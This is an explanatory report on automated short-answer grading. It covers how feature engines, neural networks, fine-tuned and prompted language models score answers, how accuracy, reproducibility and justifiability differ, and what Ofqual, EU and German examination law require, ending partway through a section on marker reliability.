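# Accuracy, reproducibility and justifiability as requirements for automated short-answer grading

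## What automated short-answer graders do and what it means to rely on one

An automated short-answer grader is software that scores a student's written answer to a question. The answer is in the student's own words and runs from a phrase to a few sentences. The score should depend on the answer's content, not on the quality of the writing. Graders are attractive because they save time. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, estimates that marking an exam for a course of sixty to a hundred students can take several days. In that study, Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, graded sixty handwritten exam papers in about 45 minutes. The papers mixed short answers with drawings and multiple choice.

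Relying on an automated short-answer grader means accepting its scores for answers that no person has marked. Whether that is reasonable depends on how close its scores are to those of trained markers, whether it would give the same scores if it graded the answers again, and whether anyone could defend a score to the student who received it.

Marking a multiple-choice question takes no judgement, since anyone with the answer key can do it. Essays are at the other end of the scale. Automated essay scoring usually deals with essays of about 300 words, and the score mostly reflects the writing. Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, places short answers between the two. A human or automated marker has to recognise when different sentences mean the same thing, but does not have to weigh a complex argument or judge style.

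### A question, a rubric and four answers

The question below adapts one that high-school biology students answered in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026). The original rubric, the written rules for earning each point, has ten criteria. The one below has two, and the answers are invented.

> Cigarette smoke contains carbon monoxide, which binds to haemoglobin more strongly than oxygen does. Explain why a high level of carbon monoxide makes it harder to exercise. (2 points)

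The oxygen criterion gives one point for stating that less oxygen reaches the muscles. The energy criterion gives one point for stating that respiration in the muscle cells therefore releases less energy.

| Answer | Text | Oxygen | Energy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place on the haemoglobin, so less oxygen reaches the muscles. Respiration in the muscle cells then releases less energy. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
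| Correct in unusual words | The smoke gas steals oxygen's seat on the red cells, so your legs run short of it and can't get enough power out of sugar. | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Partly correct | Carbon monoxide sticks to haemoglobin, so less oxygen gets to the muscles and they feel tired. | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fluent but wrong | Because carbon monoxide binds haemoglobin so strongly, the blood delivers extra oxygen to the muscles, and respiration there releases more energy than the body can use. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

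The key scientific terms are carbon monoxide, haemoglobin, oxygen, muscles, respiration and energy. The correct answer contains all six, but so does the fluent wrong answer, which reverses the causal chain. The answer in unusual words deserves full marks but contains only "oxygen". A program that counted key terms would rank the wrong answer level with the correct one and the unusual one last. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, make the same point about word overlap in general, and the language models they tested on 996 school science answers separated right from wrong better than overlap measures did. Newer software still has this problem, and AlGhamdi lists credit for keywords without the concept behind them among the failures that recurred across Claude Code's exam papers.

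Partly correct answers pose a different problem. Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026), in *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 German school answers with rubrics, point out that neighbouring score levels often differ as "X and Y" differs from "X or Y". Their example rubric gives two points for both statements and one for either. A two-point answer therefore also fits the one-point description, so a grader has to establish what is missing as well as what is there. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues measured the effect on 304 answers to two biology questions. Every AI grader did well on answers that were entirely right or entirely wrong, and worse on those in between. For answers that met four to six of the ten criteria, GPT-4o, given only two scored examples per criterion, differed from the expert on an average of three or more criteria. A second human expert showed no such dip, which suggests that these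 answers are not simply ambiguous.

A question is also easier to grade when its author can foresee the answers. *Learning to Love Edge Cases in Formative Math Assessment* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson et al., 2024) reports that fixed rules correctly scored 98.7% of about 53,000 mathematics practice answers. Most of those questions have one right result, and many of the grading errors involved right results written in a form the rules did not cover. A correct explanation in biology can take many more forms.

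### Four kinds of grader

The oldest kind is an engine built on hand-chosen features. Its designers decide what to measure in an answer, such as its length, its vocabulary or whether it contains a particular concept. Software takes these measurements and combines them into a predicted score, using a formula whose weights come from answers that people have already scored. Some early engines relied more on hand-built matching. *Automatic Short Answer Grading and Feedback Using Text Mining Methods* (2018) describes c-rater, from the American testing organisation ETS, which matches the concepts in a student's answer to those in a model answer, accepts paraphrases, and reached 84% agreement with human markers on reading comprehension. However, c-rater could not recognise wording outside its stock of paraphrases. *Characteristics of hand and machine-assigned scores to college students' answers*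 (2008) reports that when college students proposed ways to strengthen a warning, c-rater could not recognise their intent, though it was plain to a human reader.

A neural network trained on scored answers doesn't use the hand-chosen list. It converts the words of an answer into numbers and computes a score from them using layers of adjustable weights. During training, an algorithm changes the weights until the network's scores resemble the markers' scores. Nobody specifies that oxygen matters. The network learns whatever patterns in the training answers predict the score, and these may have nothing to do with biology.

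Fine-tuning starts from a language model that has already learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text, such as Google's BERT, and continues its training on scored answers. This takes far fewer of them. Sun and colleagues use a version that suits rubrics well. The model receives the answer together with the description of one score level and outputs a number *z* for how well the two match, and then does the same for each other level. A formula converts the numbers into probabilities:

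P(level *j*) = exp(*z_j*) / [exp(*z_0*) + exp(*z_1*) + exp(*z_2*)]

Suppose the partly correct answer produces match scores of 0.2, 1.5 and 1.1 for the levels worth 0, 1 and 2 points. The probabilities are then about 14%, 51% and 35%, so the grader returns 1. Training raises the probability of the level that the human marker chose and lowers the probabilities of the others.

The newest kind of grader needs no training on scored answers. A general language model, the sort behind ChatGPT or Claude, receives a prompt with the question, the rubric, the student's answer and perhaps a few scored examples, and generates text that contains a score and usually a reason for it. This does not change the model's weights. In *TeachGrade*, Yan, Shen and colleagues (2026) also have the model turn twenty teacher-scored answers per task into written guidance and a bank of comparable cases, which it then receives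 with each new answer. On a Chinese collection of exam answers in several subjects, this brought the total scores closer to the teachers' than the prompt alone did. Williamson cautions that instructing a model to apply a rubric does not make the rubric part of the model, and that nothing in the design guarantees that the score follows from the rubric.

The practical case for prompting is still strong, because a fine-tuned grader usually needs scored answers to the same question it will grade. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues trained twenty classifiers, one for each criterion of each question, on answers from 669 students. Exam boards in England seldom try out questions in advance or reuse them, so they rarely have scored answers to train on when marking begins.

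Training a grader on the question still seems to improve accuracy. On the biology questions, the fine-tuned classifiers came closer to the expert on average than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 (then their makers' newest models) with ten examples per criterion, although the GPT models did better on fully correct answers. Sun and colleagues also found that models prompted without examples generally did worse than trained ones. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) pooled 890 results on ten school questions and found that text-generating models agreed with human markers less than BERT-type models did. The best results from prompting alone in that literature came from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which are now well behind the frontier, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. Hardy also found that some of the questions people scored most consistently were the hardest for the models, which is a reason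 not to judge a grader by intuition.

The four kinds also differ in whether they are repeatable by design. A feature engine, or a neural network with fixed weights, returns the same score for the same text every time. Williamson does not claim this for fine-tuned language models and regards prompted ones as the least predictable. A prompted model generates its output piece by piece from probabilities, and the result can change between runs even when the operator sets the randomness setting to zero. The company that hosts the model may also update it without notice. A fine-tuned model that only picks the most probable score level, as in the formula above, has no random step.

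Of the four kinds of grader, only the feature engine can be fully inspected, and only if its formula is simple. An expert can work out how much each feature contributed to a score, and may find that length contributed a lot. Designers sometimes include length because it improves agreement with markers, although a long answer is no evidence of knowledge. The other three kinds use so many weights that even the people who built the model cannot follow the calculation. The reason a prompted model writes beside its score does not solve this problem, because the steps in it may not be the ones that produced the score.

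### Accuracy, reproducibility and justifiability

Accuracy is how close the grader's scores come to the reference scores, the human scores used as the standard. Williamson notes that the word fits best where a question has an objectively correct mark. Where scoring takes judgement, there may be a range of legitimate marks, and comparing scores with the senior examiner's mark measures agreement with that examiner.

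Reproducibility is whether the same answer gets the same score when it is graded again. Accuracy and reproducibility both come from educational measurement, the study of tests and their errors, which treats reproducibility as one part of reliability. Ofqual's rules require both, since markers must apply criteria accurately and consistently. The rules do not allow AI as a sole marker.

Justifiability is whether someone can defend a score with reasons that refer to the rubric and the answer, and that others can check and contest. This requirement comes more from law than from measurement. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of automated grading for law exams with answers many pages long, describes the German rules. Examiners must give a candidate the essential reasons for a grade, though not a reason for every point, and must reconsider the grade themselves if the candidate raises a substantiated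 objection. The EU's AI Act lets a candidate demand an explanation of the part an AI system played in the decision. From 2 December 2027, it also requires the makers of systems that evaluate learning outcomes to ensure accuracy, robustness and logging, so regulation now also covers what was once a matter for measurement. The survey derives eight requirements for law exams, including credit for defensible alternative solutions, resistance to manipulation and affordable cost.

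The criteria are separate because a grader can satisfy any two and fail the third. The partly correct answer earns the oxygen point but misses the energy point, for a score of 1. A grader that withholds the oxygen point and awards the energy point every time also arrives at 1. Its score is accurate and reproducible, but its reasons are wrong and would lead the student to revise the half of the explanation that was already right. Yan and colleagues report a real case in which a model gave one step of a mathematics answer 2 points and another 0, while the teacher gave each 1. The model's total still matched the teacher's, at 4 out of 12. Even their improved system, whose totals agreed closely with the teachers', gave the same credit as the teacher on only 63% of individual steps.

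A grader can also score consistently and explain its scores clearly while disagreeing with the markers. Suppose the markers have agreed to accept everyday language, so that "can't get enough power out of sugar" earns the energy point. The grader applies the rubric literally and, on every run, withholds the point because the answer never mentions respiration. This reason is true, easy to check and supported by the rubric's wording. But the score is 1 where the reference score is 2, and every student who uses everyday language loses a point in the same way. AlGhamdi describes a system that is consistent but doesn't agree with the markers as one that reproduces its own mistakes perfectly.

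Suppose a prompted language model scores the partly correct answer twice. The first score is 1 point, with the explanation that the answer doesn't mention energy. The second is 2 points, with "they feel tired" counted as a statement that the muscles have less energy. A teacher could defend either reading, and if most of the class wrote clear-cut answers, the scores overall will be close to the reference scores. But this student's score depends on which run counted. Zhao and Li had three language models score the science answers in their study three times each. A standard reliability coefficient was above 0.97 for all three, yet GPT gave an answer the same score on two runs only 36% of the time, and DeepSeek, the most consistent, did so 72% of the time. The differences were small, averaging about a quarter of a point or less on a scale from 0 to 4, but they matter to a student near a grade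 boundary.

### Validity

Scores are valid for a particular use if they support it, for example as a measure of knowledge of biology. Validity depends on the use, so no grader has it built in. Agreement with human markers is part of the evidence for validity, but Williamson, drawing on guidance from ETS and others, states clearly that it cannot be all of the evidence. If markers tend to reward long answers, a grader that rewards length will agree with them, but their agreement will be little evidence that the scores measure knowledge of biology.

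Scores can be accurate, reproducible and justifiable and still lack validity. If a class has memorised a model answer to the carbon monoxide question, the grader could give everyone 2 points, as the markers would, give 2 again on a second run, and cite the right sentence for each criterion. A teacher who took those scores as proof that the class understands how muscles get their energy would still be drawing the wrong conclusion. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues paired this smoking question with one about anaemia, in which a shortage of red blood cells sets off the same chain of events and the same rubric applies. A student who understands the chain can answer both questions, but one who has memorised the first answer may well be unable to answer the second. Testing the grader only on the first question would not reveal this.

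## Deciding how much assurance a use requires

A teacher who wants quick comments on a class's answers to the carbon monoxide question needs less evidence that an automated grader works than an exam board does. The amount needed depends on what people do with the score and how far the software determines it.

### Three uses and three roles

Practice feedback shows students what to revise, and the score has no other use. A score for course credit counts towards a grade. A public qualification, such as the GCSEs that pupils in England take at about sixteen, has the highest stakes, because universities and employers who have never met the student rely on the result.

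In each of these uses, the grader can have one of three roles. It can check markers' work by scoring answers they have already marked, so that someone can review those where the two scores differ. It can propose a score for a marker to accept or change. Or it can set the score alone.

Williamson argues that the evidence required rises with both the stakes and the AI's influence on the final result. A wrong practice score leads to some misdirected revision, which the next exercise may correct, but a student can lose a university place because of a wrong qualification result and may never find out that the result was wrong.

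The more influence a grader has over final scores, the more of its errors reach students. Suppose a grader scores 100 of 1,000 answers wrongly. If it sets the scores alone, all 100 errors reach students. If it proposes scores and markers catch half of the errors, 50 do. If it is only used to check markers' scores, its errors prompt a second look. If the reviewer then wrongly defers to the grader in one of every twenty such cases, five students receive a wrong score because of the grader.

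These numbers are invented, and the assumption that markers catch half of the errors is the least reliable. Nagl cites research showing that second markers move towards a grade they have already seen, and notes that nobody has tested whether law examiners would correct a confidently wrong proposal from a model. If markers caught only a tenth of the errors, 90 wrong scores would remain, and a grader that proposes scores would be hardly safer than one that sets them. An institution that relies on markers to catch errors therefore needs to measure how often they overrule the grader when it is wrong.

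Checking is safer, but it finds only disagreements between the markers and the grader. If both reward long answers, their scores will match and nobody will look again. Checking can still be useful. On a set of US law exams, a review of the largest gaps between the professors' grades and the model's found mistakes in both.

The kind of evidence needed also depends on what the grader is for. Williamson distinguishes systems meant to reproduce human marking, flaws included, from systems meant to improve on it. Agreement with markers is a sensible main test for the first kind, but it can't show that the second kind works, because a better score would sometimes differ from the marker's. A grader that checks markers has to find their mistakes, so a good test would include answers with deliberately wrong marks.

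Low stakes relax some requirements more than others. Students act on the reasons given in practice feedback, so a wrong reason may do more harm than a total that is off by one point. Nagl considers practice feedback the best-supported use in law teaching, but warns that generous scores mislead students and recommends telling students how uncertain the feedback is.

### Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker

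Ofqual confirmed its ban on AI as the sole marker in September 2023, when it wrote to all awarding organisations, the bodies that set and mark qualifications in England. Ofqual (2024) gave two reasons in a policy paper. The rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and Ofqual wanted more evidence before accepting the risk that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency about how AI awards marks would make the system unfair. The system issues about 11 million certificates a year through some 240 awarding organisations.

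The ban also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) states that the duty to apply criteria accurately and consistently extends to these institutions' own assessors and internal quality checks. City & Guilds, another awarding organisation, permits AI assistance under conditions. Its *Using AI with confidence* makes assessors fully accountable for the marks and feedback they give, whatever tools they use.

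Some automated marking falls outside the ban. Ofqual treats software as AI if it is adaptive and autonomous, meaning it can go beyond its original purpose and make decisions without a person. Computer marking that cannot depart from a scheme set by human experts does not count as AI. Fixed rules for a one-word answer would therefore be exempt, while a prompted language model clearly would not. A feature-based scoring engine that learned its weights from marked answers is harder to classify.

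In a working paper published by Ofqual in January 2026, Williamson still treats marking by AI alone as hypothetical. Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking in the right conditions, but finds that the evidence doesn't support a general case for it in high-stakes qualifications. An awarding organisation would need evidence about its own qualification, including its candidates, content and question types. Gathering this evidence is more practical where similar questions and candidates recur from year to year, because the cost is then easier to justify.

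The paper also considers harms that no test of accuracy would detect. Expertise in marking will decline if fewer people do it. Students may learn to write for the software, and exam boards may favour questions that it can score. Using AI for quality assurance avoids some of these problems, and Ofqual particularly supports research on this use. In the same month, Ofqual's chief regulator described in *Ofqual boss* (Bauckham, 2026) the difficulties that AI would have to overcome before it could replace human markers of national qualifications.

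On 16 July 2026 a new text replaced the policy first published as Ofqual (2024). The emphasis changed more than the rules. The old summary presented generative AI as new and as raising questions for regulators, and singled out the risks to coursework. The new one begins with both opportunities and risks, and mentions efficiency, productivity and economic growth. It commits Ofqual to enabling safe innovation, keeping its rules proportionate and continuing to manage risks. The business secretary has joined the education and technology secretaries in requesting the paper.

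Ofqual's five objectives are still fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, Ofqual's announcement as reposted by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children, states that "our regulatory approach remains the same". The ban on AI as the sole marker therefore appears to stand. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* supports this reading, observing that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM is adding AI marking to the assessment platform it sells.

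### The objection that people drift and tire too

The e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology companies and awarding organisations, welcomed Ofqual's AI update but wants faster progress. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers get tired, mark inconsistently and drift, gradually becoming harsher or more lenient. Exam boards use double marking and statistical monitoring for this reason. The association concludes that AI should be judged on whether it can make the whole process more accurate and fairer, not on whether it is perfect.

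There is good evidence that human marking is unreliable, although much of what Nagl collects concerns long law exams. In 1968, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation for a single professor was 0.58, so only a little over half of the variation in grades came from differences between the essays. In a German study, 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams with a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Short answers with a detailed rubric leave less room for disagreement, so these figures probably overstate how unreliable short-answer marking is.

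Evidence that people make mistakes isn't evidence that a grader makes fewer, or that its mistakes do less harm. Exam boards can catch many human errors because different markers make different ones. Averaging their scores exploits the same fact. If one marker has reliability *r*, and the errors of *k* markers are independent, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

For 17 markers with a reliability of 0.58, this gives 0.96, the reliability Nagl reports for the professors' average. Running one language model 17 times would average out its random variation, but not an error it makes on every run, such as rejecting answers in everyday language. That error would affect the whole group, whereas a tired marker affects only the scripts in their own pile.

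A grader's severity can also drift over time. Nagl cites a study in which model updates changed severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Language models don't tire as human graders do, but an update like this could affect a whole year group at once.

The association's main evidence is a project in which AI reached more than 91% agreement with benchmark marks on tens of thousands of answers. The software referred answers to a person when its confidence was low. The association doesn't name the project or make clear whether agreement means the same mark or a close one, or whether the figure includes the referred answers. At 91% agreement, 1,800 out of 20,000 answers would not agree with the benchmark. Most importantly, the association doesn't report how often ordinary markers matched the same benchmark, a comparison it needs to support its argument. The referrals also depend on the software's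 confidence, and Williamson warns that a language model's confidence is often a poor guide to whether it is right.

Ofqual's argument also has gaps. The requirement for human judgement explains why AI cannot lawfully mark alone, but not why the law should stay that way. The precautionary argument covers the errors that AI might introduce but not those that people already make. Transparency doesn't fully distinguish human markers from AI, since nobody can inspect a marker's thinking, although a marker can answer questions and take responsibility for a score. A ban on AI as the sole marker also doesn't settle how much the person has to do, and a marker who approves proposed scores without reading the answers adds very little. Williamson describes the type and degree of human involvement as a key regulatory question.

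The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, because the association also calls human oversight fundamental. They differ mainly over answers that the software marks with high confidence. Settling this would take a trial comparing human marking, with all its usual checks, against AI marking, with its own checks, on the same questions. Until then, human markers' mistakes are a good reason to check their work with an automated grader, but they only weakly support removing markers from a public qualification.

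### What European law requires

Ofqual's rules apply only in England. Texas, by contrast, uses software to score written answers in its state tests and lets families request a rescore. The European Union regulates AI systems and the use of personal data, but has no common rule on who may mark an exam.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, regardless of how much a particular score counts. This includes systems whose results are used only to steer a student's learning, so a school's practice tool can be legally high-risk even if its scores never appear on a report card.

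Besides ensuring accuracy, robustness and logging, the system's provider (usually the company that makes it) must manage risks, control data quality, document the system, declare how accurate it is and make human oversight possible. A university that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to intervene, keep the logs and tell candidates about the system. A public university must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

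The Act exempts systems developed and used solely for research, although its application to prototypes is uncertain. A system that only prepares a human evaluation may also fall outside the high-risk class. Nagl thinks a grader that proposes scores is unlikely to qualify for this second exception, because the proposal shapes the decision. A grader that checks human markers' work is more likely to qualify. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks finished grades for departures from the teacher's usual pattern.

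An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An institution that buys a grader now will probably still be using it then, so it makes sense to ask the supplier for logs and accuracy tests from the start.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Failing a professional exam could easily have such an effect, but a comment on a practice answer normally would not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent.

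Three rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union affect the automated grading of exams. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam, the Court held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments are personal data. A university that sends scripts to a company's language model therefore needs a legal basis and a contract that governs the processing, even if it removes the names first.

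The second ruling, *SCHUFA* (2023), concerned a credit score that one company calculated and others used. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the other party draws strongly on it. Nagl applies this to grading: if a teacher adopts a model's score as given, the grade may legally count as solely automated, even though a person entered it. Human involvement has to be meaningful, but no court has settled how thoroughly a teacher must review a grade to meet that standard.

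In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), another credit case, the Court held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied in an automated decision. This standard is hard to meet with a prompted language model, because the reason it writes may not describe how it arrived at the score. An institution can at least explain which rubric, model version and instructions it used, and what checks it made, if it kept a record of them.

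### German examination law: justifiability as a legal duty

German law gives candidates a right to a defensible grade. It particularly protects candidates in exams that control entry to a profession, because the constitution guarantees freedom of occupation. Many of the court cases concern long written exams, but the principles apply easily to short answers.

The first duty is to treat scripts equally. Each examiner may set their own standard for a task, but must apply it to every script. An automated grader therefore needs to use one rubric and one model version for the whole group. If an examiner decides halfway through that everyday language should earn the energy point, the scripts already scored under the stricter rule need regrading.

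Examiners also must not mark an answer wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently with weighty reasons, although they may give it fewer points than a stronger answer. Suppose a student explains why carbon monoxide makes exercise harder by writing that the heart has to pump faster to deliver the same oxygen, so a runner reaches their maximum heart rate at a slower pace. This explanation is sound, but a grader that applies the rubric literally would give it 0 because the student has not stated that less oxygen reaches the muscles or that respiration releases less energy.

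A related rule concerns follow-on errors, where a later step is wrong only because an earlier one was. German law forbids examiners from penalising the same mistake twice, though they still decide how much the later error should count. The fluent but wrong answer to the carbon monoxide question comes close to a follow-on error, since its writer believed that the muscles receive extra oxygen and concluded that respiration there releases more energy. The two-point rubric provides for neither follow-on errors nor unforeseen explanations, and Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested on either.

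A points scheme is an aid, and the examiner may depart from it. The law requires only the essential reasons for a grade, so an automated grader that quotes a passage for each criterion would give more detail than it has to. But a quotation only proves that the student wrote the words, and someone still has to judge whether they earn the point.

If a candidate goes to court, the judges decide for themselves whether the examiner marked a defensible answer wrong. They give the examiner more freedom on questions such as how serious a flaw is or how well the candidate presented the argument. According to VG Würzburg (2025), a ruling by the administrative court in Würzburg, examiners exceed that freedom if they make procedural errors, misunderstand the applicable law, start from incorrect facts, violate generally valid standards of assessment or rely on irrelevant considerations. An examiner who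 adopted scores that rose with the length of an answer would probably be relying on an irrelevant consideration.

Examiners must reconsider a grade after a substantiated objection. No other body can do this for them, and their original written reasons are no substitute. According to Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2024), the office that represents Bavaria in administrative courts, examiners may then look beyond the objections that would succeed on their own and rethink both the subject matter and their judgement of the answer's quality.

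Rerunning a prompted model isn't reconsideration, because the model receives the same input, without the objection. Adding the objection to the prompt wouldn't satisfy the law either, because the duty to reconsider belongs to the examiner. The examiner must also read every script during the initial grading. An automated grader can therefore propose or check scores, but it cannot grade the easy scripts alone and leave only the hard ones to the examiner.

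### Requirements for each use

The table assumes that the grader proposes scores and a person decides. A grader that only checks human markers' scores needs less evidence, and one that sets scores on its own needs more, where the law allows it. "Law" means a binding rule in the place named, and "judgement" means a recommendation based on the arguments above. The table gives no numerical thresholds because they depend on how closely human markers agree on the questions being graded.

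| Use | Accuracy | Reproducibility | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice feedback | **Law (EU, from 2 December 2027):** if the system is high-risk, its provider must declare its accuracy. **Judgement:** test individual criteria as well as totals, because students revise what the grader marks as missing. | **Law (EU, from 2 December 2027):** a high-risk system must perform consistently and keep logs. **Judgement:** tolerate small changes between runs if students know that scores are provisional. | **Judgement:** be strict here. Each comment should identify what is missing, and students should have a way to question it. |
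| Course credit | **Law (EU, from 2 December 2027):** the same duties for high-risk systems. **Judgement:** compare the grader with independent markers on the course's own questions, and count errors near grade boundaries separately. | **Law (EU, from 2 December 2027):** the same duties for high-risk systems. **Judgement:** fix the model version and rubric, grade a sample several times, and repeat the test after any change. | **Law (EU, now):** if a grade with significant effects is solely automated, the student can demand an explanation of the procedure actually applied. **Judgement:** give a reason for each criterion in every case. |
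| Public qualification | **Law (England):** assessors must apply the criteria accurately, and AI may not be the sole marker. **Judgement:** gather evidence for the particular qualification, its question types and different groups of candidates. | **Law (England):** assessors must apply the criteria consistently. **Law (Germany, professional exams):** each examiner must apply the same standard to every script. **Judgement:** regrade all affected scripts if the rubric or model changes. | **Law (Germany, professional exams):** examiners must accept defensible alternatives, give the essential reasons and reconsider after a substantiated objection. **Judgement:** adopt the same duties where the law doesn't impose them. |

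## Building the set of human scores to test against

An accuracy test compares an automated grader's scores with human scores, so unreliable human scores make the test unreliable. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* points out that the evidence for automated scores can often be no stronger than the evidence for the human scores behind them.

### Collecting and marking the answers

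The answers should be a random sample from the students the grader will serve, because other students may write differently. *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the Texas Education Agency's technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, describes a scoring engine that started with models trained on answers from earlier years. During the test period, the contractor retrained the models on a random sample of that spring's answers and rescored everything, so that the scores would reflect how students were writing and markers were scoring at the time.

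A random sample also includes blank, off-topic and unreadable answers. The agency removed these before calculating its engine's agreement with markers, because it wanted to know how well the engine applied the rubric. A grader used on its own will receive such answers, so its test set should keep them.

Some score levels may be rare. If only 5% of students earn both points on the carbon monoxide question, a sample of 200 contains about ten full-mark answers, too few to tell whether the grader scores such answers correctly. An institution can use earlier marks to find more, then have markers score the extra answers afresh. It must then weight the results by how common each score is among all students' answers. Suppose a grader matches the reference score on 90% of answers worth 0 or 2 points but only 60% of those worth 1. A test set with equal numbers at each level gives 80% agreement. If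 half of all students' answers are worth 1 point, agreement across all of them is 75%.

Two trained markers should score every answer without seeing each other's scores or the grader's. A marker who saw the grader's score might drift towards it, which would make the grader look more accurate than it is. Texas keeps its engine's scores from its markers for this reason. Drawing the markers from a larger pool and assigning answers to them at random helps prevent one harsh marker from setting the standard for a whole question.

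Markers will disagree on some answers, and the institution should decide beforehand how to settle these disagreements. In Texas, a second marker reads 25% of the short answers that people score, and an expert decides whenever the two scores differ. That is reasonable in a programme with millions of answers, but nobody catches a marker's mistakes in the other 75%. A test set is small enough for two markers to score every answer, although the expert still will not see an answer if both markers make the same mistake. The institution should keep both original scores after the expert has decided, because they show how reliable the markers are.

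Finally, the developers must keep the test set apart from anything they use to build the grader. For a trained model, this means leaving the test answers out of the training data. This rule is easier to break by accident with a prompted model. A developer who reads the grader's mistakes on the test set and rewords the prompt to fix them has fitted the grader to those answers. Trying five models on the test set and keeping whichever does best has the same effect. ETS recommends comparing candidate models on other data and using the test set only for the one chosen.

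Texas only partly kept to this. The contractor used 70% of the scored answers to train the engine's models, 15% to combine them and 15% to test the result. But it also used the test answers to build the software that flags scores that are too uncertain to use without human review. Those answers could still test the engine's scores fairly, but not the software's flagging. The agency's main finding, that every question met all its criteria, comes from the full random sample, which was also the source of the training answers.

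### Known questions and new questions

A grader that does well on new answers to a question used to build it may do badly on a new question, so the two cases need separate tests. For the first, the developer uses some of the answers to the carbon monoxide question to build the grader and the rest to test it. A good result means the grader can score other students' answers to that question. It may have learned that "less oxygen" earns a point, which is little help with a question about photosynthesis. To test the grader on new questions, the developer has to withhold whole questions, with their rubrics and all their answers, until the grader is finished.

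*Determinants of grader agreement* (Padó and Padó, 2021) explains that a trained model grading a new question usually has to compare each answer with a correct one and judge which differences matter. The distinction between known and new questions also applies to prompted models, since a prompt refined on ten questions may suit those ten better than an eleventh. A teacher who writes new questions every term should therefore ask for results on new questions, even if the supplier's results on known ones look better.

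### How far markers agree

Padó and Padó analysed six collections of short answers that two people had scored. They counted two scores as agreeing if they differed by less than half of the available points. On a question worth 2 points the scores had to match, but on one worth 3 points a one-point difference still counted as agreement. Their counts give these rates:

| Answers | Number | Agreement |
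|---|---|---|
| US citizenship quiz | 6,979 | 96% |
| US school tests in science and English | 17,207 | 90% |
| Reading comprehension, learners of German | 4,384 | 86% |
| Reading comprehension, learners of English | 566 | 86% |
| Three of the US school questions, answered in German | 903 | 83% |
| University programming class, in German | 1,768 | 77% |

These rates are probably somewhat high for short answers in general. The definition of agreement is lenient on longer scales, and Padó and Padó excluded one well-known collection whose two sets of scores were inconsistent, probably because its markers had no rubric or model answers.

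Markers agreed less on long answers and on wrong ones. The odds of agreement were about three times as high for correct answers as for incorrect ones on content questions, which tested simple recall, but only about 1.3 times as high on questions that tested understanding. Padó and Padó suggest that rubrics describe what a right answer contains and seldom cover how to mark a wrong one. Markers also disagreed about unusual answers to content questions. For example, one person answered "gold" when asked why the first colonists came to America, and the accepted answers included "economic opportunity", which may or may not cover "gold".

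The rubric's scale can also cause markers to disagree. A reading question asked for three requirements from a German job advertisement, and a student named two. The only possible marks were right and wrong, so one marker accepted the answer and the other rejected it. They could have agreed on partial credit. An institution that finds many such cases while building its test set should fix the rubric and have the answers marked again before it tests the automated grader.

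Agreement can be far lower on open-ended work. For *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, Messer, Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 28 university students to grade first-year Java projects, which are much longer and less constrained than short answers. The students were in seven groups of four, and every member of a group graded the same 40 projects for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, on a 14-step scale from F to A++. Most had never graded before, which is typical of teaching assistants.

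The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions. The average across groups was 0.22 for correctness and below 0.1 for the other three qualities. One project received a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness, mainly because two markers penalised it heavily for opening three windows and the other two did not. Alpha can understate agreement when most grades are similar, as they were here, but a measure designed for that situation gave averages of about 0.6, still below the threshold.

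Messer and colleagues also repeated one project from the first batch of 20 in the second, to check whether markers agreed with themselves. Six of the 28 markers noticed. Of the 22 who didn't, only one gave the project the same four grades both times. The average change was 1.79 steps for correctness and between 1.25 and 1.57 for the other qualities, although these averages seem to include the six who noticed. In interviews, 24 of the 28 said they had graded consistently. One repeated project per person is weak evidence about any individual, but it does show that consistency has to be measured, even when markers are confident in their own. Repeating a few answers in a short-answer test set would take very little extra work.

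Agreement between markers also depends heavily on the question, even in experienced organisations. In an ETS case study of five questions worth one or two points each, agreement between two markers ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. The measure was quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which corrects for chance and counts large disagreements more. An average over all five questions would hide the ones whose human scores are too unreliable to test an automated grader against.

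### The ceiling that marker error sets

Errors in the human scores limit how well any grader can appear to do. In the standard theory, a human score *H* is the sum of a true score *T* and a random error. The true score is the average that an unlimited number of trained markers would give the answer. A single marker's reliability, *r*, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores.

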